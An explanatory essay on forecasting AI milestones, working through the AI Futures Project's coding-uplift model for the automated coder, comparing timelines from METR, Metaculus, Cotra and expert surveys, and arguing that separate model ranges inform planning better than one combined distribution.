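The AI Futures Project has a simple model for dating the automated coder. It starts with coding uplift $U$, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that $U-1$ doubles every $D$ months. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U^*$, it arrives after

$$D\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. These give 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028.

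The model's date varies by two and a half years depending on one uncertain parameter, the uplift. The date is September 2027 if Anthropic's employees are right that their uplift is already 4, and April 2030 if the uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers close to the lowest plausible value.

The group's full model also uses revenue and METR's time horizon to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for confidence, but the methods share assumptions about growth in compute and efficiency, and the same people chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results beforehand but accept that their existing views may have biased their choices. One of them, Eli Lifland, has seen a model go wrong in this way. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he had set his own median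 later, at 2030, to allow for unknown errors. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

Differences between models can be larger still. The compute model forecasts that AI will complete one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the time-horizon trend does, even though both start from the same past data. The table gives central dates from several approaches, but they are for different milestones, so they can't be compared directly.

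| Approach | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, with doubling times of 89 to 218 days | One-month tasks at 50% reliability | January 2027 to May 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's uplift estimates | Automated coder | May 2028 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Cotra's compute model, as she revised it in 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
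| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that can beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than writing code. But Sarma and colleagues note that a question's wording can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also found that people with similar training and the same information often disagree strongly.

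In hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them, so choosing the wrong law usually added little error. That result depended on production growing steadily. Trend and investment models of AI should likewise agree while compute grows at its usual rate, and diverge if it stops doing so.

Combining the models into a single probability distribution can hide how much they disagree. Suppose one model forecasts a milestone between 2027 and 2029, and another forecasts it between 2035 and 2037. With equal weights, the combined median falls somewhere around 2032, outside both ranges. The weights are also hard to justify under deep uncertainty, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project each assign their own.

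It is more informative to give each model's range separately, with the conditions under which it applies. A government deciding how quickly to prepare could then check whether a plan would work in both 2028 and 2036, rather than aiming for 2032. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios and agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a review, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own. A sustained fall in chip purchases should also prompt a review, because the trend and compute models would forecast different dates from then on.
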